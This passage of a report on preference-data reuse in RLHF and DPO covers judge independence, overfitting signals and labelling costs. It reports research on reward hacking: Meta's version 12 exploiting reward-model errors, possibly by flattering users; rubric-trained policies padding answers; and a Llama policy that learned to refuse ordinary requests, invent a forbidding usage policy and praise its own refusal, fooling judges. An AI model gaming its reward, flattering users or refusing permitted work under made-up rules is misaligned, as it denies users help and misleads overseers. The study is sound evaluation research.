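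Meta had three annotators label each pair and found that noisy labels can easily hide progress. When it scored reward models against one randomly chosen label per pair, training on these pairs raised accuracy from about 59% to at most 61.5%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from about 67% to between 71% and 73%. Training only on unanimous pairs made little difference, so Meta needed the extra labels mainly for evaluation.

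### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Before each release, Meta calculated how often its reward model scored the new version's response above the previous version's. It then tested the new version on randomly selected users for a week. Engagement breadth measures how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth measures the amount of use among people who used them at all.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
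|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic and the lowest on internal traffic, which consists of conversations with staff and contractors. Its engagement depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had exploited the reward model's errors on user traffic. They set a ceiling of 65% for later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and began treating a large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning.

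The idea behind the ceiling is that a single round rarely produces a very large real improvement, so a very high win rate probably includes some exploitation of the reward model. Even successful versions had higher win rates under the reward model than under human judgment. For versions 2 to 7, the average win rate over the previous version was 56.3% under the reward model and 51.3% under human judges.

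The exact figure of 65% has little support, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it and brought the two largest gains in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 respected the limit, but their results show version 14 at 68.1%. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the difference between user and internal traffic, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the others. But version 12 is only one failure, and another developer's safe range would depend on how much changes between versions.

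The failure may also have come from Meta's experiments with direct rewards from models that predict user behavior, such as whether someone will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model tends to be flattering, so a policy can raise the predicted score by flattering users. After version 12, Meta used these models only to help select responses for supervised training. The versions also differed in features such as image generation, which Meta introduced in version 9 and credits with part of the later gains.

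All these results concern engagement, which is a questionable proxy for quality. A model could raise both measures by flattering people or drawing out conversations, without being more useful.

### Recent prompts against old ones

One of Meta's experiments isolated the effect of prompt age. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the older ones. The policy wrote new responses in both runs, so old prompts can make training less effective even without old responses or labels.

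One likely reason is that each prompt in this system contains the conversation so far, including replies from whichever model was in use at the time. Policies tend to imitate the style of those replies. When Meta hid all emojis from the reward model, the policy still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response within 120 training steps, apparently by copying the conversation history. Old prompts could pass on an old model's style in the same way. They may also reflect what people were asking for months earlier. The effect would probably be smaller for single questions with no previous replies.

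### Old data as protection against forgetting

Data that no longer improve a model may still be worth keeping. After Llama 2 lost some of its ability to rhyme, Meta mixed old examples into new training so that the model would retain earlier skills, a practice called rehearsal. The usual test for exhaustion, whether further use brings a gain, would not detect this benefit, so a developer would also need to check what happens when the old data are removed.

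Meta used rehearsal for its social characters too, adding supervised and preference data from Llama 3.1 to preserve general abilities. By version 14, the model scored 84.5% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, about the same as the standard Llama model of its size (83.6%). However, it scored 58.7% on a mathematics benchmark and 55.8% on a coding benchmark, compared with 68.0% and 86.0% for the standard model. There was no run without the Llama data to show how much rehearsal reduced these losses.

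Forgetting is also a central concern for companies that adapt a finished open model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.5 for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team changed all the model's weights and built an inexpensive set of tests to check which skills it retained. They report that the average score across their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5 and that forgetting almost disappeared. However, the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and a measure of robustness from 66.7 to 60.3.

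Snowdon is a version of Qwen3.5 trained to follow different values. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8. A developer who updates preferences on one subject should therefore keep testing the behavior that earlier training established on other subjects, and may need the old data to restore it.

### How much preference data matter in late 2026

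Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and into distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Olmo 3 offers the clearest public measurement of what preference training still adds. These are average scores for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, each from a single evaluation:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.1 |
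| With DPO | 72.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| With DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.2 points even when reinforcement learning followed it. But the reinforcement learning stage in this test lasted only 1,000 steps, and a longer one might have made up some of the difference.

How much preference training contributes depends on the task. For Ai2's 32-billion-parameter chat model, preference training with DPO raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 12.7 to 35.2, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.8. DPO also raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures chat quality, from 42.2 to 69.7, but that score fell to 59.8 during reinforcement learning, even though that stage also rewarded chat responses that a language model rated highly.

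These pairs differ from the human comparisons that Anthropic and Meta collected. For the reasoning model, the labels depended only on which of two Qwen models wrote each response. Because the chosen responses came from a model stronger than Olmo 3, the method is partly distillation. Developers can use computing time to generate new pairs of this kind for each model, so they have less reason to reuse old ones. Reuse matters most when the judgments must come from people, as with professional translators' corrections or users' preferences in conversation.

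Chen, Parker and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because it requires a stronger teacher and rarely produces a model that surpasses that teacher. They used reinforcement learning for research tasks and contrasting examples to teach values. They also directed experts' work to subjects that existing data covered poorly, which is another way to use scarce human effort efficiently.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how many human comparisons they use to train their current leading models, how many of those come from earlier rounds, how many times they train on them or when they discard them. They also don't publish tests comparing old data with new for these models. Anthropic's detailed account dates from 2022, and Meta's latest figures are for entertainment chatbots based on a 2024 model. Ai2 publishes far more, but its models are smaller and most of its preference labels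 come from other models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading labs have found better ways to reuse human judgments or have mostly replaced them.

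## Which measurements show that a dataset has stopped helping

To tell whether a dataset has stopped helping, a developer needs held-out judgments from a judge whose errors the policy has not learned to exploit. These judgments cost money and usually reveal a decline only after it has begun. The training run itself provides cheaper signals, such as the loss or the margin. To compare signals, a developer needs to know what each one measures, how early it changes, what it costs and when it is misleading.

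### What makes a judge independent

Rising reward on held-out prompts is evidence that a policy did not merely memorize its training prompts. If the same judge also scored the training prompts, though, the rise can't rule out that the policy learned to exploit the judge, since a trick that works on one set of prompts will often work on another. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports such a rise using the same judge for both sets, and acknowledges that it has no comparison with people or other judges.

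A useful held-out judge makes different errors from the judge or labels used in training. A judge trained on other comparisons has not memorized the same mislabeled pairs, and one from another model family may have different biases. But models from different families can still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially related ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.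 A held-out judge should therefore be unrelated to the policy as well as to the training judge.

Adding more judges does little to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

On 1,000 preference pairs, the errors of nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.44, so the panel was worth 2.0 independent votes. Adding judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this above 2.3, the reciprocal of the correlation. The panel chose correctly on 92.7% of the pairs, while its best member did so on 95.5%.

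Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. When the nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, they all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the three most similar pairs all combined judges from different companies. By a rough estimate, panels of human annotators were worth four to six independent votes.

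Different kinds of automated judges can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a separate type of grader. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes counting the contradictions that models share, which requires no correct labels. If two judges both answer yes to a question and yes to its negation, they must share at least one error. The count is only a lower bound on shared errors because it misses those that both judges make consistently, such as always preferring flattery.

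### How to read the gap between training reward and held-out score

The gap between the two scores usually widens even while training still helps, so a growing gap alone is not a reason to stop. Suppose that over three epochs the win rate goes from 50% to 60%, 70% and 75% under the training judge, and from 50% to 56%, 59% and 58% under the held-out judge. The held-out gain was 60% of the training-judge gain in the first epoch and 30% in the second. In the third, the held-out score fell, assuming the test was large enough to detect a one-point change. If the training judge's errors were simple noise, this share would stay constant, as Gao and colleagues proved for normally distributed scores. A falling share suggests that the policy is increasingly exploiting the training judge.

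Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar measurement on a 7-billion-parameter model that answered medical and scientific questions. They used rubrics, which list what a good answer to each question should contain, instead of preference pairs. During training, one judge decided which criteria each answer met. The model trained for five epochs on the same questions with the same judge. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers for evaluation only.

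Every 25 steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three evaluators rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

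By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the newly credited criteria appeared to have been credited in error. The policy trained with that judge peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical test, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward didn't show this decline, because it peaked at or near the last checkpoint. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench at the end.

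These shares may be too low, because one lenient evaluator could keep an error out of the count. OpenAI made GPT-5.4 and both training judges, so GPT-5.4 may share some of the judges' leniency. The researchers also ran each configuration only once.

A held-out judge can also fail if it applies the same incomplete criteria used in training. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three evaluators preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, so the rubrics did little to discourage padding. At least one held-out judge should therefore decide which response is better overall, without the training criteria.

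Meta used a related idea when it compared win rates on user and internal traffic, but it changed the prompts and kept the reward model the same. This comparison can catch exploitation that works on only one kind of prompt.

### When the policy fools the held-out judge too

High scores from a training judge can hide a drop in quality, even when that judge was trained to match the one used for evaluation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges on its scores. When these judges scored without reasoning first, most policies trained against them eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger training judges delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

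The researchers also trained judges to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning. Policies trained with these judges got high scores from them and from the gold judge. But one of the trained models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy did not allow essays.

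The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of responses to a different set of prompts, from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. When judges learned from the gold judge's scores but not its reasoning, the gold judge did give low scores to the policies trained against them. A model that taught the training judge how to reason is therefore a poor held-out judge. GPT-4.1 didn't teach the training judge, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

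Reading a few responses would have exposed this trick. The researchers inspected 100 responses and found the trick used consistently. An automated reader might do some of this checking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, cites a "judge-blind" auditing agent that flagged all six exploited runs in one experiment.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out test

An independent judge still gives inflated results if a developer keeps using it to choose checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have true win rates of 50%, and each answers 200 test prompts. The standard error of each measured win rate is 3.5 points. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the selected checkpoint will appear to win about 56.6% of the time. There is an 85% chance that at least one checkpoint has a measured win rate of 55% or higher.

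With 2,000 test prompts, the expected result of the best checkpoint falls to 52.1%. The inflation is also smaller when checkpoints succeed and fail on the same prompts, as checkpoints from one run often do. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the best of the 20 would average 54.7% on 200 prompts. Testing the selected checkpoint once on fresh prompts removes this bias.

The problem is harder when each decision depends on earlier results. A developer might see a poor score, change β, and test again on the same prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with a random label and 10,000 random attributes, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout set. They kept attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets and combined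 500 of them into a classifier. No classifier can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new examples with random labels, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because it combined many tiny accidental correlations.

Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what the developer learns from each test. An algorithm called Thresholdout handles every measurement as follows:

1. It computes the result on both the training set and the holdout set.
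2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout result with some noise added and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, a threshold of four points prevented the false discovery. In theory, the number of measurements can grow exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this restriction on measurements that reveal overfitting as the method's main limit.

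The proven guarantee is impractical for preference tests because it requires about 4.5 million judgments for 20 checkpoints, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use.

A developer can use one set of prompts freely for tuning and reserve a second for confirming important results. This protects against lucky samples but not against a biased judge, because a judge that overrates confident answers will do so on every new set of prompts.

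### Loss, accuracy and margin on recorded pairs

These three statistics take almost no extra compute and begin to change immediately, but they measure how the policy ranks recorded responses, not the quality of what it writes. In experiments on UltraFeedback, selecting a checkpoint by validation loss has already led to the wrong choice. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives one theoretical reason. DPO converts the policy's probabilities into predicted preferences, which is correct only when the policy has reached the objective's optimum. Before then, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate.

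Ranking accuracy is useful only early in training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that, within one epoch of DPO training on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, accuracy and win rate at first rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that more training will help, though accuracy that never rises may indicate a broken training run.

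A wide margin between chosen and rejected responses is also an unreliable sign that a dataset is still helping. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters for one epoch with several methods. On UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO runs with excessively large margins lost quality after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch.

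### Whether chosen responses become less likely

The margin can grow while the chosen response loses probability, so a developer can also track that probability directly. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, tested this signal across 16 DPO settings. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model handled simulated customer-service requests by calling software tools. It trained on 161 pairs, each contrasting an action from a successful attempt at a task with one from a failed attempt. The chosen reward is positive when the chosen actions have become more likely than they were under the reference model. Tang gives details for three settings:

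| Result | β | Learning rate | Steps | Chosen reward | Margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall, deployed | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% |
| Overfitted | 0.20 | 0.000005 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% |
| Severe forgetting | 0.15 | 0.000008 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% |

The first two settings differ only in the number of steps. If training ran on one GPU with eight pairs per update, 100 steps were about five epochs and 150 steps were more than seven. The longer run reduced the model's score on banking tasks to 0.01. The model trained with the setting that produced the highest margin and accuracy did worst, and it lost earlier skills on airline and retail tasks. Tang concludes that a positive chosen reward was a better guide than margin or accuracy.

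The evidence for this rule is thin. The banking score was only 0.06 before training and 0.07 for the deployed model, so it had little room to fall. The deployed model's chosen reward was barely above zero. Tang studied one model, reported no error bars and tested it on the same tasks that supplied the training pairs.

Shi and colleagues found that a higher probability of chosen responses did not reliably accompany a higher win rate, and that the best checkpoints often had probabilities in the middle of the range. Slightly lower probabilities were associated with more varied responses and better general performance, while higher ones were associated with better recall of facts.

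Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A customer-service step often has only one or two correct actions, so making a correct action less likely does harm, whereas an open-ended question has many good answers, and a policy can move from the recorded one to a better one. Making a recorded response less likely can also help when that response is outdated. StalePO improved translations by deliberately doing this to old corrections. A negative chosen reward is therefore most worrying when the developer still wants the model to give the recorded response.

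### Output diversity and other signals from the policy's probabilities

Shi and colleagues propose monitoring how the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which is high when all ten are about equally likely and low when one dominates. With DPO and IPO, entropy rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate. With a hinge loss like SLiC's, entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, which made unlikely tokens more common, so a developer would need to monitor both quantities. Neither requires a judge, but at best they reveal the peak as it happens. The evidence comes from one company's models, scored by a single reward model.

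Mahmoud and colleagues designed another signal for training with rubrics. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the policy has absorbed the criteria. In all four main runs, this signal had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the reward from the three evaluators, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

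However, the signal cannot reveal flaws in the rubric. With the stronger judge, the signal kept improving to the end, even though the evaluators preferred the original model when they judged without rubrics. Preference pairs come without a rubric, so a developer would have to write one before using the signal.

KL divergence also takes little compute to measure, and it rises from the first steps, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives no threshold that would apply to other models. A rise also doesn't show whether the model is moving toward good responses that the data cover or toward responses unlike anything in them. KL divergence can still help a developer schedule evaluations. If response quality in earlier runs with the same recipe peaked at around 30 nats, it makes sense to run most of the evaluations near that value.

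### Testing the reward model on the current policy's responses

To check whether the policy now produces responses that its reward model can no longer score reliably, a developer can score those responses with several reward models and measure how much the models disagree. This check needs no new labels, and disagreement may rise before quality falls. Anthropic's split test of two reward models is an example.

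Agreement among the reward models in an ensemble is less informative because, as Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, they may all make the same errors on unfamiliar responses. By Kohli's formula, five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2 independent models. Training each model on different comparisons, as PEPO does with its policies, should lower the correlation.

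New labels provide a more direct test. Dai and colleagues collected responses from RLHF runs and sorted them by whether they contained any token that the reward model's training data did not support in that context. They paired each response with one from the initial model and used a gold model to label the better one. The reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as training continued.

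If their share rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy would fall from 74% to 67%. With 500 new labels at each of two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, so the developer would probably detect the drop. The same test works for DPO if the developer uses the reward implied by the policy's probabilities.

Accuracy can also fall because the new responses are closer in quality and therefore harder to rank. To separate the two causes, a developer can train a second reward model on some of the new labels and test both models on the rest. If the second model does much better, the old model was out of date, as in Meta's monthly comparisons. If both do poorly, the pairs may be difficult or the labels noisy.

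A judge's accuracy on old responses does not reliably predict whether gold scores will collapse when policies are trained with it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gold scores collapsed only for the policies trained with the larger judge.

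### The signals compared

The table ranks the signals by the strength of the evidence that they track the quality of the policy's responses. It leaves out response length and the distance between proxy and gold score distributions because neither tracks quality reliably.

| Signal | How early it moves | Cost | When it misleads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind comparisons by people | When quality changes | Highest | Small or reused tests, human biases | Closest to the goal itself |
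| Judge from another model family, without the training criteria | When quality changes | Moderate | Shared errors, reused prompts | Detected declines in several experiments, but a policy has fooled such judges |
| Reward-model accuracy on new labels | Probably before quality falls | Hundreds of labels per checkpoint | Pairs that are harder to rank | One simulated experiment and Meta's production data |
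| Disagreement between reward models | Probably before quality falls | Several reward models | Errors that all members share | Anthropic's split test and simulated experiments |
| KL divergence | From the first steps | Very low | No general threshold | Many experiments show declines at high values |
| Probability difference with and without a rubric | Near the peak | Low, no judge | Flawed rubrics | Strong correlations, but in one study |
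| Entropy and total probability of the top ten tokens | Near the peak | Very low | Pattern depends on the training method | One study |
| Probability of chosen responses | Early | Very low | Open-ended tasks, outdated responses | Conflicting |
| Validation loss, ranking accuracy and margin | From the first steps | Very low | Can improve while quality falls, or worsen while it rises | Several studies found them unreliable |

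## How to decide between reusing old data and collecting new

A developer whose old preference pairs may no longer improve the model can train on them again, relabel or reweight them, or collect a new batch. The best choice is the one that improves quality most per additional dollar, with quality measured by a held-out judge. There is no published rule for making this choice, but a developer can build a reasonable procedure from the evidence on drift, mismatch and evaluation. No study has tested that procedure as a whole.

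### Comparing marginal gains

Dividing each option's gain by its cost is misleading, because another pass over old pairs costs almost nothing. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, estimate that training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters costs $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example in computing, compared with $0.50 to $1 for a human annotation. At those prices, a second DPO pass over 20,000 pairs costs at most $6, while 20,000 new labels cost at least $10,000. The ratio could therefore favor reusing the old pairs even if the gain were only a hundredth of a point.

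It is more useful to ask what the expensive option adds to the cheap one:

cost per extra point = (C_fresh − C_old) / (G_fresh − G_old)

Here C is the cost of an option and G is its gain in win rate. If another pass adds half a point for $6 and a fresh batch adds three points for $10,000, the batch adds 2.5 more points than the pass, at about $4,000 per extra point. The developer must then decide whether a point is worth that much. If another pass would do harm, its cost and gain both count as zero, since the developer can skip it.

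Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closest to a published rule in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which they trained reward models on public preference data that people and language models had checked. They suggest that a developer stop spending when another million checked pairs adds less than some chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the average benchmark score, but they don't compare new data with reuse in this rule. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives a condition under which a fixed budget should include some preference data, but it depends on statistical quantities that a developer would first have to estimate.

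### What a new label costs

Recent estimates of the price of a human label differ more than a hundredfold. Lambert and Liu and colleagues give figures for preference pairs, while *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cover classification tasks, which usually require less reading.

| Source | Task | Label from people | Label from a model |
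|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Preference pairs | $1 to more than $10 | Less than $0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Preference pairs | $0.10 to $0.70 | – |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Sentiment | About $0.55 for three annotators | $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, at most $0.0025 with a self-hosted model |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 with GPT-5.2 |

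Labels from an expensive model that reads and writes thousands of tokens per example can cost nearly as much as labels from crowdworkers. Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but relatively unbiased, and model-generated data as consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove bias.

A small set of human labels can sometimes replace a much larger one. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a few human labels to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, which then labels the remaining pairs. In a small human evaluation, IPO with these labels beat a baseline trained on 50,000 original labels, 100 times as many as the probe needed. DPO with the same labels did worse than that baseline, so whether a small set is enough depends on how well the training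 method tolerates label errors.

### Testing old and fresh data side by side

A developer can compare the options on a small scale before paying for a full batch:

1. Choose the judge, the number of comparisons, the highest acceptable price per point and the largest acceptable drop on general benchmarks. Write these down before training anything.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each of several thousand prompts, and have people label the pairs. Reserve some of the pairs for testing.
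3. Test the old reward model on the reserved pairs. If its accuracy has dropped, train a second reward model on the remaining fresh pairs for comparison.
4. Train two short branches from the same checkpoint, one on old pairs and one on fresh pairs. Use the same number of pairs, updates and settings for both.
5. Compare the branches with each other, and compare the old-data branch with the starting checkpoint. Hide from the judges which model wrote each response, randomize the order and compare responses of similar length.

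Fixing the number of comparisons in advance prevents the common error of stopping as soon as a difference is significant. If two models are equally good, a developer who checks the results ten times and stops this way has about a 19% chance of a false finding, instead of 5%.

The benchmark limit is needed because win rates can rise while a model loses other abilities. In the harmlessness experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some policies won more than 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

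The branches should not be too short, since Wang and colleagues found that results were noisy with fewer than 5,000 training examples. Testing on a smaller model takes less compute, but the results may not carry over to a larger one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ranges of good settings found on small models usually held for larger ones, but the single best setting transferred less reliably. Those experiments tested how to divide a budget between supervised and preference training, though, not between old and new pairs. Fresh data might also look less valuable when tested on a small model, since Ai2's newer preference mixture helped its 70-billion-parameter model more than its 8-billion-parameter one.

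The two comparisons together suggest what to do next:

| Old-data branch against the checkpoint | Fresh-data branch against the old-data branch | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Better | No measurable difference | Keep using the old pairs |
| Better | Better | Buy fresh pairs if the extra gain is worth the price, and test a mixture |
| No better | Better | Stop repeating the old pairs, and buy fresh ones if the gain is worth the price |
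| No better | No measurable difference | Examine the fresh pairs and the training method before buying more |

If training on new data gives disappointing results, new data could still be useful, because the problem may be how the developer built the preference pairs, as it was with Ai2's first replacement for its OLMo 2 data. But *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* reports that the current model's own responses are not always better for DPO than existing ones, so a developer should not assume that new data will work better.

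### How small a gain a test can detect

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/n), where n is the number of comparisons on separate prompts. With 1,000 comparisons it is about 1.6 points, so a measured win rate of 51% has a 95% interval from about 48% to 54% and cannot be distinguished from 50%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points requires about 2,400 comparisons, and plus or minus 1 point requires about 9,600.

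Even these numbers are too low for reliable detection. If the true win rate is 52%, a test with 2,400 comparisons will miss the gain about half the time, because half of all measured results will fall below 52%. The next table shows how many comparisons give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 800 | $800 |
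| 53% | 2,200 | $2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $19,600 |

Confirming a one-point gain with human judges can therefore cost more than the data that produced the gain. A model could make the 19,600 comparisons for $196, at a cent each, but its biases could easily be larger than one point.

A developer can also test less often and let small gains add up. If each of five rounds adds about one point, the final policy should beat the first by about five points, which 800 comparisons would probably detect. This comparison shows whether the rounds helped overall, but not which round stopped helping.

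### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 20,000 old pairs and is considering collecting 50,000 new ones at $1 per label. Human comparisons for evaluation also cost $1 each. The developer would pay up to $3,000 per point of win rate.

The current policy writes responses for 6,000 new pairs, and people label them. The developer reserves 1,000 of these pairs for testing and trains a new reward model on the other 5,000. The old reward model ranks 70% of held-out old pairs correctly but only 61% of the reserved new pairs. The new reward model ranks 68% of the reserved pairs correctly. The new pairs are therefore not much harder than the old ones, and the old reward model is out of date.

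The developer then trains one branch on 5,000 old pairs and the other on the 5,000 fresh ones. Each of the two evaluations uses 2,400 comparisons:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old-data branch against the checkpoint | 50.5% | 48.5% to 52.5% |
| Fresh-data branch against the old-data branch | 54% | 52% to 56% |

The old pairs no longer measurably improve this model. The fresh pairs add about 4 points for $5,000, or $1,250 per point. At the lower end of the interval, they add 2 points, or $2,500 per point, which is still within the limit.

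This does not justify buying all 50,000 pairs at once, because later pairs will probably add less. The developer orders another 10,000 and repeats the evaluation. If the new pairs add 3 points, the price has risen to about $3,300 per point, and the developer stops.

The initial test cost $10,800, of which $6,000 went to labels and $4,800 to comparisons. Since 5,000 of the labeled pairs can also be used for training, deciding whether to buy more data cost $5,800. That is reasonable before a $50,000 purchase, but for a small batch, such as one costing $5,000, it is cheaper to buy the data and evaluate the result.

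Buying in installments is not always possible. Lambert describes a six-week contract for about $500,000 as a smaller one, and says teams should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for quality problems. A developer facing such a commitment should run the test on a pilot order before signing. The training and evaluation systems also need to be ready when deliveries begin, because data often go stale if a team cannot use them promptly.

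### Relabeling old pairs

Relabeling a pair costs about as much as labeling a new one, because a person has to read two responses either way. Relabeling saves money only if the developer can find the labels most likely to be wrong. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the higher-scored response matched the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The reward model also makes mistakes, so a mismatch shows only that a pair should be rechecked. At $1 per pair, rechecking a mismatched quarter of 20,000 pairs costs $5,000, compared with $20,000 for all of them.

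Liu and colleagues' results show how much old pairs can gain from such checks. They collected public preference pairs over eight rounds and trained reward models on several versions of the data. These are average benchmark scores:

| Treatment of the old pairs | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Doubtful pairs removed by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
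| Doubtful pairs removed with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with wrong labels reversed instead of discarded | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Without human guidance, reversing labels helped almost no further (74.5 after eight rounds). People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models handled the rest, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. However, these results are benchmark scores for reward models. Better labels do not make old responses more like the current policy's, so a relabeled dataset needs its own branch in the test. A reweighted dataset also needs its own branch, because the simulated experiments provided only weak evidence for reweighting.

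### Choosing which prompts to use

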